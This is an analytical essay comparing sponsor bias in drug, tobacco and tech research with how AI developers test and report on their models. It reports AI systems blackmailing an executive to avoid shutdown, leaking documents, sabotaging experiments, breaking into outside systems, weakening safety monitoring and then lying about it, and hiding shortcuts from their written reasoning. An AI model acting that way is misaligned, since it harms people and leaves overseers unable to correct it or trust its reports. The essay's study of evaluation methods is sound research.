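Even if the rat was insensitive, it is hard to say what was wrong with using it. Every experiment has to balance false alarms against missed harms. A very sensitive animal will react to things that would never hurt a person, and an insensitive one will miss things that would. The right balance depends on how bad each mistake would be, which can't be determined from the data. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. A plastics company could argue that bisphenol A is useful, that a false alarm would be expensive, and that it weighed the two mistakes differently from its critics. We might object to the company's ethics, but that is different from saying that the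 research was bad.

Wilholt (2009), in *Bias and values in scientific research*, accepted that values enter into research but held that some of it is still defective because of what its sponsors wanted. He argued that scientists can't recheck every decision their colleagues make, so they depend on shared conventions, such as which animals to use for which chemicals. The precise balance a convention strikes may be somewhat arbitrary, like the side of the road on which people drive, but everyone has to know what it is in order to trust anyone else's results. On his account, research is biased when someone breaks a convention of the field, written or unwritten, to make a preferred result more likely. The choice of rat therefore counts as bias, even though no choice would have been neutral.

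Wilholt's other example shows that strict standards can also serve a sponsor. In a study funded by chemical manufacturers, the epidemiologist Richard Doll excluded brain cancers when he estimated the risk of death from vinyl chloride because, he argued, the only evidence linking them to the chemical came from the study he was reassessing. Asking for more proof sounds like good science, and in this case it made the chemical look safer.

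Ohnesorge objects that the conventions may be bad. Drug companies leave an estimated 95% of their phase 1 trials, the first safety tests in people, unpublished. This breaks no convention, but publishing the results would make harms easier to detect without making benefits harder to detect. He would therefore criticise the use of the rat because it is poorly suited to detecting oestrogen-like harm, regardless of what toxicologists customarily use.

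The objection has more force in AI than in toxicology. AI developers have few settled conventions on how hard to push a model, how many times to run a test or what score is alarming, so there is often no convention for a study to break. Ohnesorge's criticism applies even without a convention, because it concerns whether the test would have found the danger if it were there. An AI developer could check this with a positive control, by running the test on a model it has trained to have the dangerous ability or habit.

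### Meta's thresholds for benefits and harms

Researchers can also favour a sponsor by setting a looser significance threshold for benefits than for harms. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, compared the thresholds in several studies of Meta's platforms. In research on benefits to well-being, Meta accepted p < 0.1, which means that chance alone would produce such a result less than one time in ten. Collaborative studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election used a stricter standard, correcting for the number of outcomes they tested.

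One of these found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump among people who left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. The correction raised the p-value to 0.076, and the researchers treated the result as not significant. The corrected value would still have passed the threshold for benefits.

Using a lenient significance threshold for benefits and a strict one for harms favours the sponsor, even if each threshold is defensible by itself. A team that tests twenty outcomes at the usual 0.05 threshold should expect about one false positive if there are no real effects, so it ought to correct for that. Bak-Coleman and colleagues chose their examples to support an argument and did not count thresholds across all of Meta's research, so the pattern may not be general.

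A study's length and the outcome it measures can also favour the sponsor. Experiments on social media often ask people to stop using it for a few weeks, which may not reverse harm that built up over years. When Twitter tested its crowd-sourced fact-checks, it measured how much less people engaged with a post after a note appeared. Most of the sharing had happened by then, so the effect on total sharing would have been much smaller.

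### Keeping the best of several pilots

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also point out that a company can revise a study's design in private and register only the version it likes.

Suppose that an AI model does something harmful in 10% of runs, averaged over all reasonable ways of testing it. Any one design gives a figure that is too high or too low by a random amount, with a standard deviation σ of 3 percentage points. A team pilots k equally good designs and keeps the one with the lowest rate. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), then:

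expected result = true rate − e(k) × σ

Here e(k) is the average of the largest of k random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a team wants an alarming result, it keeps the highest rate instead, and the minus sign in the formula becomes a plus.

| Designs piloted (k) | Expected shift, e(k), in standard deviations | Average result if the team keeps the lowest | Average result if the team keeps the highest |
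|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6.5% | 13.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.4% | 14.6% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.4% | 15.6% |

Two teams that each ran ten pilots could report about 5% and 15% for the same model, with accurate data in both cases. Most of the shift comes from the first few pilots, so a team doesn't need to run very many. A team can also do much the same thing unintentionally, by revising its test whenever the result looks wrong and stopping when it looks right.

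Whether the shift persists in a repeat depends on why the pilots differed. If they differed only because each was small, new runs of the chosen design will average 10%. But if the wording of one scenario produces fewer harmful responses, the low figure will recur, even in a preregistered replication. If each source accounts for half of the variance, half of the shift will remain. The calculation also overstates the problem if the pilots share most of their tasks, because their errors will then tend to be in the same direction.

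### Weak elicitation

An AI developer can make its own model look weak, and therefore safe, by putting little effort into eliciting its capabilities, much as a drug company can make a rival's drug look less effective by testing it at too low a dose.

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models. Its paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that testers can improve a trained model's performance in many ways, such as by writing careful prompts or giving it access to outside tools. Much of the difference in performance comes from how long the model may work, which testers limit with a budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

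UK AISI found that in hacking tests each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Suppose a model solves 20% of the tasks with 1 million tokens per attempt, and each doubling adds 8 points. With 32 million tokens, five doublings later, it would solve 60%. A developer that stopped at 1 million could truthfully report 20%. UK AISI argues that if the score is still rising when the test stops, the result is a lower bound on what the model can do.

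A low token limit can completely hide a model's ability to do a hard task. UK AISI's hacking task "The Last Ones" takes a human expert about 20 hours. No model the institute tested could solve it with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. With a limit of 10 million tokens, every model would have scored zero.

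Even a test with a large compute budget can understate what a model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models more tokens and repeated tries but used only one simple scaffold (the software through which a model takes actions and sees their results). It describes its results as a conservative lower bound because better scaffolds can raise scores substantially.

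A low score isn't evidence of a commercial motive, though. Large budgets are expensive, and academics with nothing to sell also underrate models. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, checks whether papers disclose details such as tool use, scaffolding and the model's reasoning settings. It warns that researchers can pass these checks and still get poor performance from a model, for example by writing weak prompts.

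One partial remedy comes from the debate over inductive risk. Ohnesorge discusses the philosopher Gregor Betz's proposal that scientists state the conditions attached to a result instead of simply accepting or rejecting a claim. A developer could report that its model "failed within 10 million tokens, without internet access", which is much less likely to be wrong than saying the model can't do the task. Readers would still have to judge whether a real attacker would face the same limits.

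### The same choices in other AI tests

Most of the choices in a drug trial have a counterpart in AI testing, and AI testers can make them in either direction.

| Choice | In a drug trial | In an AI test that reassures | In an AI test that alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator or baseline | A placebo instead of the best existing drug | An earlier model that was already risky | Perfect behaviour, so that every lapse counts |
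| Dose or effort | Too little of the rival drug | A small budget and basic prompts | Expert help that few attackers could get |
| Outcome measure | The side effect that the rival is known for | Only explicit threats count as blackmail | Any odd move in a game counts as cheating |
| Length | Too short for a slow-starting rival | Too few runs to catch rare behaviour | Runs continue until the first bad case |
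| Population | Patients who have already failed on the rival | A version of the model that refuses the questions | The models on which the team refined the scenario |
| Threshold | 60% of the rival's effect counts as similar | A pass mark just above the likely score | Any score above zero |

Comparing each new model only with the previous one can hide a steady increase in risk. If each model gives harmful help 4 percentage points more often than the last, no single comparison looks dramatic, but after five models the rate has risen by 20 points. Comparing a model with perfection can exaggerate risk. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique by researchers at UK AISI, argues that random variation and ordinary mistakes will always produce some lapses, so a rate above zero proves little.

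They also give an example of an overly broad outcome measure. A study of models playing chess against a strong program reported that the models often hacked the game. OpenAI's o3 did try to rewrite the board in 74% of its games, and DeepSeek's R1 in 8%. But the study's definition of hacking also covered unexpected moves, which may just be bad ones.

A small change to a threshold can reverse a study's conclusion. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one virology task, just above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80. A threshold of 0.85 would have made that result reassuring, so Anthropic's choice led to the less convenient conclusion for the company.

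### Anthropic's blackmail experiment

Anthropic's 2025 "Agentic Misalignment" experiment is the best-known case of a contrived scenario with an alarming result. The researchers gave an AI agent called Alex access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to shut the agent down and was having an affair. They recorded whether the agent used the affair to threaten him.

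The team ran the scenario on models from several developers. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, which later repeated the experiment on smaller models, reports blackmail rates of 80% to 96% for the leading models in the original experiment. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 was at the top of that range. In companion scenarios, the team tested whether a model would leak confidential documents, or cancel an emergency call and let the executive die.

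Summerfield and colleagues object that the scenario left the model almost no alternative to blackmail. The experimenters acknowledge in their supplementary material that they closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The result therefore shows that models can produce blackmail, but gives little idea of how often they would do it in a less artificial setting.

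The critics compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed hours of video of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. A researcher who keeps rewriting a scenario until the model misbehaves may be doing the same. The critics worry that people who are afraid of AI will be quick to read intent into the result.

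Critics also complain that the experiments lack control conditions. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. It may waver between the two, and nobody would consider that dangerous. But when the conflict is between finishing a task and shutting down, researchers treat the same wavering as evidence that the model resists shutdown. A fair experiment would include both versions to test whether the threatening subject matter makes a difference.

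These are good objections to using the 96% as an estimate of risk, but they are much weaker against the experiment as a demonstration. One case is enough to refute the claim that a safety-trained model would never blackmail a person to avoid being shut down, however strange the scenario, provided the researchers disclose what they did. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can illustrate what a model is able to do. It is a mistake, though, to go from saying that blackmail can happen to saying that it happens 96% of the time without adding that the researchers built the scenario to produce it.

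Readers therefore most need to know how hard the researchers had to work to produce the behaviour. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* suggests measuring how long this takes. Blackmail on the first attempt would be far more worrying than blackmail on the two-hundredth rewrite, even if the final rate were the same.

### How much the rates depend on the scenario

When UK AISI researchers first built tests of whether models would act against people's wishes, they typically saw no cases and had to modify the tests to get any (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026, *Propensity Inference*).

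Järviniemi and colleagues warn that adjusting a scenario until a model misbehaves can lead to circular analysis. For example, a team might threaten a model with replacement, see no misconduct, and adjust the scenario until some appears. If the misconduct falls when the team then removes the threat, the team might conclude that the model was protecting itself. But because the team tuned every detail to the version with the threat, almost any change would probably have lowered the rate. The researchers consider this kind of tuning acceptable for demonstrating that a safeguard can fail, but not for explaining why a model misbehaves.

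To reduce the problem, the researchers preregistered the study and tested each adjustment on randomly chosen versions of the scenario and randomly chosen models. They then varied 12 features of 11 scenarios across 23 models, collecting 628,653 samples. Six of the features would matter to a system pursuing its own goals, such as a threat of replacement or a conflict with its users. The other six, which included the date and the style of the instructions, were unrelated to such goals.

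The two groups explained the models' behaviour about equally well. Where goal conflicts and explicit goals made a clear difference, they raised misconduct in 92% of cases, as expected. Whether the misconduct would achieve anything had little effect, which is some evidence that the models were not calculating their chances of survival. The team cautions that it still tuned its scenarios to produce misconduct and that the results may not apply to ordinary use.

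A few lines of instructions can greatly change how often a model resorts to blackmail. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* added three lines encouraging the model to use all available information, including personal information, and the blackmail rate for Ministral 8B, a small model, rose from 18% to 68%. Its sequel, *From 8B to Frontier*, tested 22 models with 100 runs per condition. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 91% of runs with the standard instructions, 71% when told that a compliance team would review its actions, and 9% when told not to jeopardise human safety. The rates for other models changed little. DeepSeek Chat's went from 72% to 74% with the safety instruction.

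*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* found that the rate of harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points across three models as the stated chance of an audit rose from zero to 95%. When a researcher reports only one rate, the choice of instructions can therefore make it much higher or lower.

Scoring can also favour the sponsor. *Prism*, a project that uses AI to examine evaluations, found that small changes to the prompt led GPT-4.1 to blackmail indirectly, for example by asking an ally to make the threat. The experiment's automatic scorer counted only messages that mentioned the affair directly to the victim, so it missed these cases, and the measured blackmail rate could fall even if the model behaved just as badly.

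Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored 0% or 1% in *From 8B to Frontier* under every instruction tested. That may be a real improvement, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 also identified the scenario as a test, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. If so, the scenario would show no harm whether or not the danger exists, like a toxicity study that uses rats insensitive to the chemical. A clean result on one scenario also doesn't show that a model is safe in others. Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed anyone, yet it leaked confidential documents in 49% of runs.

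Another complication arises when a developer's researchers compare its models with competitors'. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that included Anthropic staff, tested whether models would secretly sabotage an AI experiment they had objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 did so once, and the other ten models, including all of Anthropic's, never did.

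The team had refined the scenario especially against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.5. Tuning a test on a competitor's model could make that model look worse, as a 12 mg dose could for risperidone. Tuning on Opus 4.5 as well makes simple favouritism less likely. Lynch and colleagues disclose all this and warn readers not to rank models by their sabotage rates. Twenty runs are also too few to support a ranking, since a model with no sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%.

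## What gets published and how it is described

A company can run a fair trial and still mislead doctors by not publishing the result or by writing it up as a success. It is usually hard to measure how often this happens, because unpublished trials don't appear in journals. Antidepressants are an exception, because the FDA has its own records of the trials.

Companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in an application to sell a drug. They specify the main outcome and the method of analysis in advance, and later submit the results and raw data, which FDA statisticians check. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants and searched journals for the trials in those reviews. When they couldn't find a trial, they contacted the company.

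The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 (51%) of the trials positive, 24 negative and 12 questionable. In a typical questionable trial, the drug failed on the main outcome but did well on several secondary ones.

Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published as positive, and 3 were published as failures. A doctor who read every published trial would have seen 48 of 51, or 94%, reported as positive.

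Withholding some trials and relabelling others contributed about equally to the rise in the success rate. If the same 51 trials had been published with accurate write-ups, 37 (73%) would have been positive. Withholding trials therefore raised the success rate from 51% to 73%, and relabelling 11 of the published ones raised it to 94%.

In each of the 11 relabelled trials, the drug had no significant effect on the main outcome. Nine of the articles omitted that outcome, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable result. A reader would have struggled to notice, because few of the articles in the study identified the main outcome.

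The drugs also looked more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data. Their average advantage over placebo was 0.31 standard deviations across all 74 trials in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals. With a standard deviation of 8 points, as in the invented trial in the first section, the advantage would grow from 2.5 points to 3.3. All 12 drugs looked better in the journals, by 11% to 69%. All 12 also beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's data, so doctors were right that the drugs worked but had reason to overestimate how well.

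Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. The missing trials weren't noticeably smaller, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153 for the published ones. Some of the missing trials may have appeared in articles covering several trials, which the team didn't count. Journals are harder to blame for the relabelled trials, because an editor without the FDA's files couldn't easily have known that the main outcome was missing.

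These results support Oostrom's view that publication bias explains much of the sponsor effect. In the FDA's data, unpublished trials had an average effect of 0.15, compared with 0.37 for published trials. But the FDA's files cover trials that companies ran to win approval, while most of Oostrom's trials came later, and no regulator had a comparable list of them.

### Newer antidepressants

In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

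| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Trials the FDA judged positive | 38 | 15 |
| – published as positive | 37 | 15 |
| Trials the FDA judged negative or questionable | 36 | 15 |
| – published accurately | 3 | 7 |
| – published as positive | 11 | 2 |
| – not published | 22 | 6 |
| Average effect in the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

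Companies and their authors accurately published 47% of the newer trials that weren't positive, up from about 10% of the older ones. (The count for the older trials is 4 of 37 in the follow-up and 3 of 36 in the original paper.) Turner and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to trial registration rules, though they think lawsuits and bad publicity might have had a similar effect.

All the remaining problems involved two of the four drugs. The FDA had seven trials of vilazodone, two positive and five negative. Journals published both positive trials and none of the negative ones. A later review article called the five unpublished trials "astonishingly unfavorable" and had to cite the FDA's documents for them.

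Two negative trials of the other drug, desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a joint article, which reported a significant benefit. The article pooled the trials and did not use the planned method for handling patients who dropped out. When Turner and colleagues pooled the same trials using the FDA's figures, the effect was 0.10, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.28, so pooling alone wouldn't have produced a significant result. The article didn't give the separate results until the fifth page of its results section.

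For the two newest drugs, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, every trial was published in agreement with the FDA's judgment. Four drugs are too few to show that the problem has gone away, but the record for newer drugs is much better than for older ones.

### Publication bias without a company

Companies sponsored all the trials in both studies, so neither compares company-sponsored trials with others. Researchers with no drug to sell also leave failures unpublished. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* (de Vries, Roest and colleagues, 2018) reports that 13 of 55 trials of psychotherapy for depression funded by the US National Institutes of Health were never published. That is 24%, compared with 31% for the older antidepressants, but with so few trials the difference could easily be due to chance.

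The write-ups of psychotherapy trials also presented the results favorably. An earlier analysis had classed 49 of 142 papers as negative, but only 12 of the 142 abstracts concluded that therapy worked no better than the control. De Vries and colleagues couldn't check what each trial was originally meant to measure, so they can't say that any particular abstract was misleading.

Publication bias therefore produces a sponsor effect only if the funder affects which results go unpublished. A company wants its own drug to do better. An academic who compares two companies' drugs may want a striking result, but has less reason to care which drug it favours. If both leave dull results unpublished, the academic's published results will be exaggerated in both directions, while the company's will lean towards its own drug.

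Publication bias may also have been unusually bad for the older antidepressants. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* found that 4 of 24 trials in the FDA's files were unpublished. None of the four was favourable to the drug, but the published effect was only slightly larger than in the FDA's data, and the difference wasn't significant.

### Spin

Spin is wording that makes results look better or worse than the data warrant. Unlike the relabelling that Turner and colleagues found, spin leaves the unfavourable result in the article.

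De Vries and colleagues give the example of a 1986 article on fluoxetine (Prozac). The article reported a p-value of 0.10 for its main result, which missed the usual threshold of 0.05, yet it concluded that the drug's effect was "significantly more marked than the effect produced by placebo". Someone who read only the conclusion would think the trial had succeeded.

The different forms of bias add up. De Vries and colleagues followed 105 antidepressant trials, most of them from the 2008 study, and 52 of these had negative or questionable results. Only 25 of the 52 were published in a journal, and 10 of those were reported as successes. Of the other 15, 11 were described with a positive slant, such as a remark that patients on the drug had at least done numerically better. Only 4 of the 77 published trials plainly reported that the drug had not beaten placebo.

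Even those four were hard to find, because other papers cited positive trials about three times as often as negative ones. A doctor who followed references would mostly have found positive trials.

### Ghostwriting and Study 329

In ghostwriting, a company pays a writer to produce an article, and academics who contributed little appear as its authors. In the best-known case, Study 329, SmithKline Beecham (now part of GSK) sponsored a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 adolescents.

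The article on the trial appeared in 2001 under the names of academic psychiatrists. It described paroxetine as "generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents", as Lacasse and Leo (2010) note in *Ghostwriting at Elite Academic Medical Centers in the United States*. Documents from legal proceedings later showed that the drug had failed on all eight measures of benefit in the trial's protocol.

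Documents from the lawsuits also revealed that a writer at Scientific Therapeutics Information, a medical communications company, had written the article. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* (McHenry, 2010) reports that she produced every draft from a summary of the study report, with limited input from the named authors. The published article thanked her for "editorial assistance". SmithKline Beecham sent the article to doctors who prescribed the drug to teenagers, a use that the FDA had not approved.

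In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud. More than a decade after the original article, independent researchers reanalysed the trial with access to the original case records of about a third of the patients. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* reports that they reclassified some side effects, including events the company had recorded as "mood lability" that they judged to be suicidality. They concluded that the trial had not shown the drug to be effective or safe.

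An article can also mislead by leaving out harms. *Ghost Management* (Sismondo, 2007) reports that an article in a leading journal on Merck's "Advantage" trial of Vioxx omitted some of the deaths among participants, and the article's first author later distanced himself from it.

Nobody knows how common such cases are, because most of the evidence comes from lawsuits. More than 14,000 plaintiffs sued Wyeth, claiming that its menopause drug Prempro had caused breast cancer. About 1,500 documents on ghostwriting became public only because a journal and *The New York Times* asked the court to release them. *The Haunting of Medical Journals* analyses these documents. Its author was a paid expert witness in the litigation, which is a conflict of interest, but took no payment for the article. *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts* lists five other drugs, including olanzapine, for which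 the courts had kept the documents sealed.

Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, accepts that researchers' conflicts of interest matter, but argues that they account for only part of the pharmaceutical industry's influence. About 70% to 75% of the industry's trial spending goes to contract research firms instead of independent researchers. Companies and their contractors design, analyse and write up most company-sponsored trials, so they can influence the results without having to sway an academic's judgement. Sismondo also takes the Cochrane review as proof that industry funding biases results, but the review doesn't prove this, because companies may simply test better drugs.

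His description fits AI developers well, except that they don't hide their role. A system card carries the developer's name, so nobody mistakes it for independent work, but the developer still chooses which results to include.

### Dropping drugs that do badly

A high success rate can also arise without anyone hiding anything. Companies usually test a drug on a modest number of patients in phase 2 before they pay for large phase 3 trials. They drop most drugs that do badly in phase 2, a practice called selective continuation.

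Suppose companies start with 100 drugs, of which 40 work. In phase 2, 60% of the drugs that work get a significant result, and so do 5% of those that don't, which makes 24 + 3 = 27 drugs. The companies take only these 27 into phase 3, where the larger trials detect 90% of the drugs that work and 5% of those that don't again get a significant result. About 22 of the 27 succeed, or 81%. If the companies had taken all 100 into phase 3, only 39% would have succeeded.

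Adda, Decker and Ottaviani tested this explanation in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results across phases* (2020), using results that sponsors had reported to ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry. They linked phase 2 trials to later ones. Significant results were more common in phase 3 than in phase 2, and for large companies selective continuation from phase 2 to phase 3 explained almost all of the difference.

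For small companies, part of the difference remained unexplained. The number of their phase 3 results also jumped right at the threshold for significance, which can be a sign that someone adjusted the analysis or left out results that narrowly missed the threshold. A small company may depend on a single drug, so it has more to lose from a failed trial.

Dropping a weak drug spares patients from pointless trials and isn't misconduct. It may explain part of the 89% success rate that Siena and colleagues found among highly cited trials. But it can't explain the gap between 51% and 94% that Turner and colleagues found, because both figures describe the same trials.

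The same thing could happen in AI. A developer that releases only the models that pass its tests will publish mostly reassuring system cards, even if every card is accurate.

### Meta's research on children

Technology companies don't have to file their internal studies with a regulator like the FDA, so most of what outsiders know about their unpublished research comes from leaks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues explain that industry scientists generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need the company's approval to publish. Because these companies constantly collect data on their users, their staff may also come across harms they never set out to study.

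Four Meta staff members gave the US Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company hid research on risks to children from its apps and virtual-reality headsets. According to the documents, employees had worried since at least 2017 that children were lying about their age to use headset products meant for older users. The four allege that Meta deleted and edited evidence of harm, and that its lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children who used the headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

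Meta's reply could be at least partly true. US law restricts what companies may collect from children under 13 without a parent's consent, so a careful lawyer might give the same advice at a company with nothing to hide. But if researchers never collect the data, the company has no finding to suppress, and even a complete leak of its documents would not show how many children were harmed.

Reviewing research before publication can also distort the record even if no one deletes anything. Facebook employees published a paper reporting that hate speech fell substantially after the platform banned several important accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that hate speech had spiked during protests in 2020 and then declined across all platforms, so almost any measure taken then might have looked successful. They know of no Facebook paper on a measure that failed. They suspect there were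 earlier failures but have no direct evidence of any.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues take the leaks as a sign that companies suppress much more. That is plausible, but people leak documents because the contents are alarming, so the leaks are weak evidence of what a typical internal study finds.

Companies can also penalise researchers who publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired the AI researcher Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract work on problems with large language models. Google says she resigned.

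### Departures from OpenAI

In October 2026 David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced that he had resigned. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care.

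Robinson also criticised OpenAI's habit of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

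Robinson was better placed than almost anyone to know whether the reports left things out. But his complaint, as these outlets describe it, is about haste and culture, not that the company hid bad results. It is a reason to worry about how thoroughly OpenAI tests its models.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff bears more directly on what outsiders hear. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

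Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to independently audit the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

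OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told *Fortune* it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on information, but it didn't disclose the details or connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. The company later described a "significant breach of trust" and denied that it had fired the three for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

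The three denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and that IT had not acted on her request to remove it.

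The news site *The Information* had published an article about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. The letter also denied that the three had leaked concerns about this to the site.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because someone whose job is to brief an auditor could still share something that company rules forbid. Neither side has published enough for an outsider to settle the matter, which would require knowing what the three shared and what they had permission to share.

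The dismissals could make OpenAI's staff more cautious whichever account is right. According to the letter, former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If employees can't tell which conversations with an auditor might get them fired, they are safest saying less. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR or restrict auditors' access. OpenAI announced in November that METR would be one of four outside groups to work inside the company, so it has not ended that work.

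### The bad news that developers publish

AI developers do publish findings that make them look bad. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as *Fortune* reported that month in "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents". Four days later the company described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News.

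Google described one of its own mistakes that month in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During a training run, Google had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The model then openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, which would have looked like progress to anyone who read only the reasoning. But the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

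These disclosures are good evidence against the idea that developers hide everything unfavourable. They don't tell us how much developers hide, because the number of published cases depends on two unknowns:

published cases = cases the developer found × share it published

OpenAI published 19 cases. If that was 95% of the cases it found, it found 20, and if it was half, it found 38. The makers of the older antidepressants accurately published 3 of their 36 unsuccessful trials. At that rate, OpenAI would have found 228 cases. There is no reason to think its rate is that low, but the count of published cases alone doesn't rule it out. A doctor who read the three accurate antidepressant articles might similarly have concluded that companies published their failures.

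For the same reason, we can't rank developers by how much bad news they publish. A company that finds 20 incidents and publishes 19 looks worse than one that finds 200 and publishes 5, and a company that barely searches for incidents looks best. Outsiders who punish companies for each incident they disclose may reduce disclosures without reducing incidents, much as Google's penalty did with shortcuts.

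The published cases may not be typical. When an agent breaks into another organisation's computers, the victim may notice and go public, so the developer gains less by staying silent. If a model does something alarming in an internal test, probably only the developer knows. Google's account is useful evidence because outsiders would have been unlikely to discover the training error themselves. But Google also used the account to explain its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, so it wasn't entirely unflattering.

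Developers also have some control over when bad news comes out. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to the magazine *Information Age*. Someone who counted published incidents in July would have missed it.

Turner and colleagues could measure what was missing from the published literature because companies had to register their trials with the FDA before they knew the results. No comparable public list exists for the tests AI developers run on their own models.

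## How tobacco companies influenced research by choosing whom to fund

Companies can also influence research they don't run, by choosing which scientists to fund. Tobacco companies did this for more than forty years. Outsiders know a good deal about how, because lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to release millions of internal documents.

By the 1980s, one of the companies' main worries was passive smoking, or breathing the smoke from other people's cigarettes. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published an analysis of 106 review articles on its health effects. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998) reports that 31 of the reviews had authors with ties to the tobacco industry, and 29 of these (94%) concluded that passive smoking is not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 reviews (13%) reached that conclusion.

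All the reviewers were summarising research on the same smoke, so a difference in products can't explain their different conclusions. It may partly explain why drug companies' trials succeed more often, if the companies test better drugs.

Barnes and Bero calculated that the odds of a review finding no harm were 88.4 times as high if its authors had industry ties (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* says they controlled for the review's quality, whether it was peer reviewed, which diseases it covered and when it was published. The BMJ article says that authors with industry ties were "88 times more likely" to find no harm, but this confuses odds with probabilities. They were about seven times as likely (94% did, against 13% of other authors).

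The interval is wide because only two of the reviews by authors with industry ties found harm. Even the bottom of the interval, an odds ratio of 16.4, would raise 13% to about 72%. The study was much less informative about the other factors. The odds ratio for quality could be anywhere from below 0.1 to 67.5, so Barnes and Bero couldn't tell whether better reviews reached different conclusions.

Barnes and Bero can't have relied on funding statements alone to identify the 31 articles whose authors had industry ties, because three quarters of the 106 articles did not disclose their funding. An author can also have ties to the industry without having taken its money for a particular review.

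The comparison doesn't show whether tobacco companies changed some authors' conclusions or looked for authors who already doubted the danger. In at least one case, a company changed a conclusion. Philip Morris commissioned a review of sudden infant death syndrome, and its author at first concluded that second-hand smoke was an independent risk factor. After company executives intervened, he wrote that its role was "less well established", according to *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review*. He disclosed the funding but not how far the company had shaped the article.

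### How the Council for Tobacco Research chose projects

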